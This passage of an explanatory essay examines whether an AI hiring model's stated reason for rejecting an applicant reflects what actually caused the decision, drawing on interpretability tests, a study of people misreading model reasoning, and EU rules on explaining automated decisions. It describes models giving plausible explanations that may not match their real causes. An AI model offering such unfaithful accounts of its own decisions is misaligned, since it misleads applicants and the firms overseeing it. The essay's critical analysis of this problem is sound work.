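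None of the tools improved the predictions. The one that describes activations in words made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. The descriptions usually contained both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but stated that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

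In one failure, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video platform Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped using that name when the researchers changed the setting. Opus had concluded that Gemma picked a celebrity, because xQc is a famous streamer and the tool's descriptions mentioned many others.

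Opus could only read activations in the test, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment. Altering activations, for example by swapping "spider" for "ant", can give stronger evidence, though Eftekharizadeh found that scrambled controls reproduced much of one apparently good result. A warehouse firm that rents its model from a developer usually can't read or alter the model's activations.

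Reading a model's written reasoning closely cannot replace these tests. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people with university degrees reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving grade-school math problems, and asked them to identify which earlier sentence a later one depended on. To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model continue. If the next sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one.

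Each of the 50 questions offered four candidate sentences, only one of them right, so guessing would score 25%. Participants averaged 29%, and the best scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21%, worse than guessing, on Qwen's.

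The test may exaggerate the problem. In the paper's sample question, about a man running sprints, the right answer was the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began with what it should find first instead of writing "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing it changed the order of the text, but perhaps not the facts behind the solution. The study shows that people can't tell which sentence prompted the next one. They might be better at judging whether a profile's missing software led to a rejection, but the text reading well is no reason to assume so.

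### Whether to ask more of AI than of people

These checks hold a model to a stricter standard than most firms apply to a human recruiter. John Zerilli and colleagues object to this double standard in a 2019 paper that is a main source of the parity argument. They argue that people justify actions to one another in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, and that an automated decision needs the same kind of explanation. In their view, requiring an account of a system's inner workings would demand more than is necessary or helpful. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in a 2022 reply, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

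The checks with edited profiles test only whether the stated reason, in everyday terms, affected the decision. They don't require an account of the model's inner workings.

There are also practical reasons to require more testing of a model than of a person. A recruiter can't judge the same profile 60 times without remembering it, but a firm can give a model a fresh prompt for every run. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with 5 to 15 different edits, costs one or two dollars. Testing a model also has a larger benefit, because one model may screen applicants for many employers and repeat the same fault at each. Where people can be tested just as easily, for example by sending recruiters matched applications, the same argument supports testing them too.

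### What EU law requires

European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarizes case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too weak. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision.

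The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court said this means explaining "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court added that a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

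A model's own account, without further evidence, is a poor way to meet this standard. The word "actually" rules out reasons that merely sound suitable, and the model's paragraph about inventory software may be one of those. Rerunning the profile with different details would give results much closer to what the Court described. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it applies most clearly if the firm accepts the model's "no" without a recruiter's judgment.

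Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring tools. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the organization using the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

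It is unclear when applicants can start relying on this right. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, and the obligations for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). But the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*), and the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by its own terms it already applies. However, the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk is in the delayed part, so a firm could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The courts have not yet settled the point.

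The model's explanation can't satisfy Article 86 by itself, whenever that article takes effect. The model has no information about whether the recruiter read its answer carefully, overruled it in other cases or simply clicked "reject", so only the firm can explain the system's role in the decision. The model's paragraph could help describe the main elements of the decision if the recruiter had checked the reason it gave and adopted it. Otherwise the firm would need evidence of what led to the rejection.

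### What the applicant and the firm can learn

A stated reason can help the rejected applicant contest the decision even if that reason played no part in it. The applicant might reply that the "stock control platform" in the profile is inventory software. The firm would then have to correct the mistake or find another reason, and changing the reason would itself be suspicious. But the applicant may still not get the interview if something else caused the rejection. An applicant who suspects that their name made the difference needs the firm to rerun the profile under other names, because its absence from the model's explanation is almost no evidence that it didn't matter.

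An explanation can be a useful lead for a firm looking for faults in its screening tool. If the model keeps citing inventory software for jobs that don't require it, the firm should investigate, whether or not the explanations are accurate. Even if the explanations never mention race or sex, the firm still has to test for bias with large numbers of matched applications, and repeat the tests when it changes models. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap in OpenAI's models reversed between 2023 and 2024 and was no longer significant in 2026.

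The model's explanation is least useful for finding out what the model computed. Suppose that adding inventory software to the profile reliably turns the "no" into a "yes". The firm then knows that the software mattered and can truthfully tell the applicant so. It still doesn't know whether the model compared the profile with the posting point by point or reacted to an overall impression of a well-matched candidate. Either process could produce the same decisions on every profile the firm tested, and the same explanation when the recruiter asks why.
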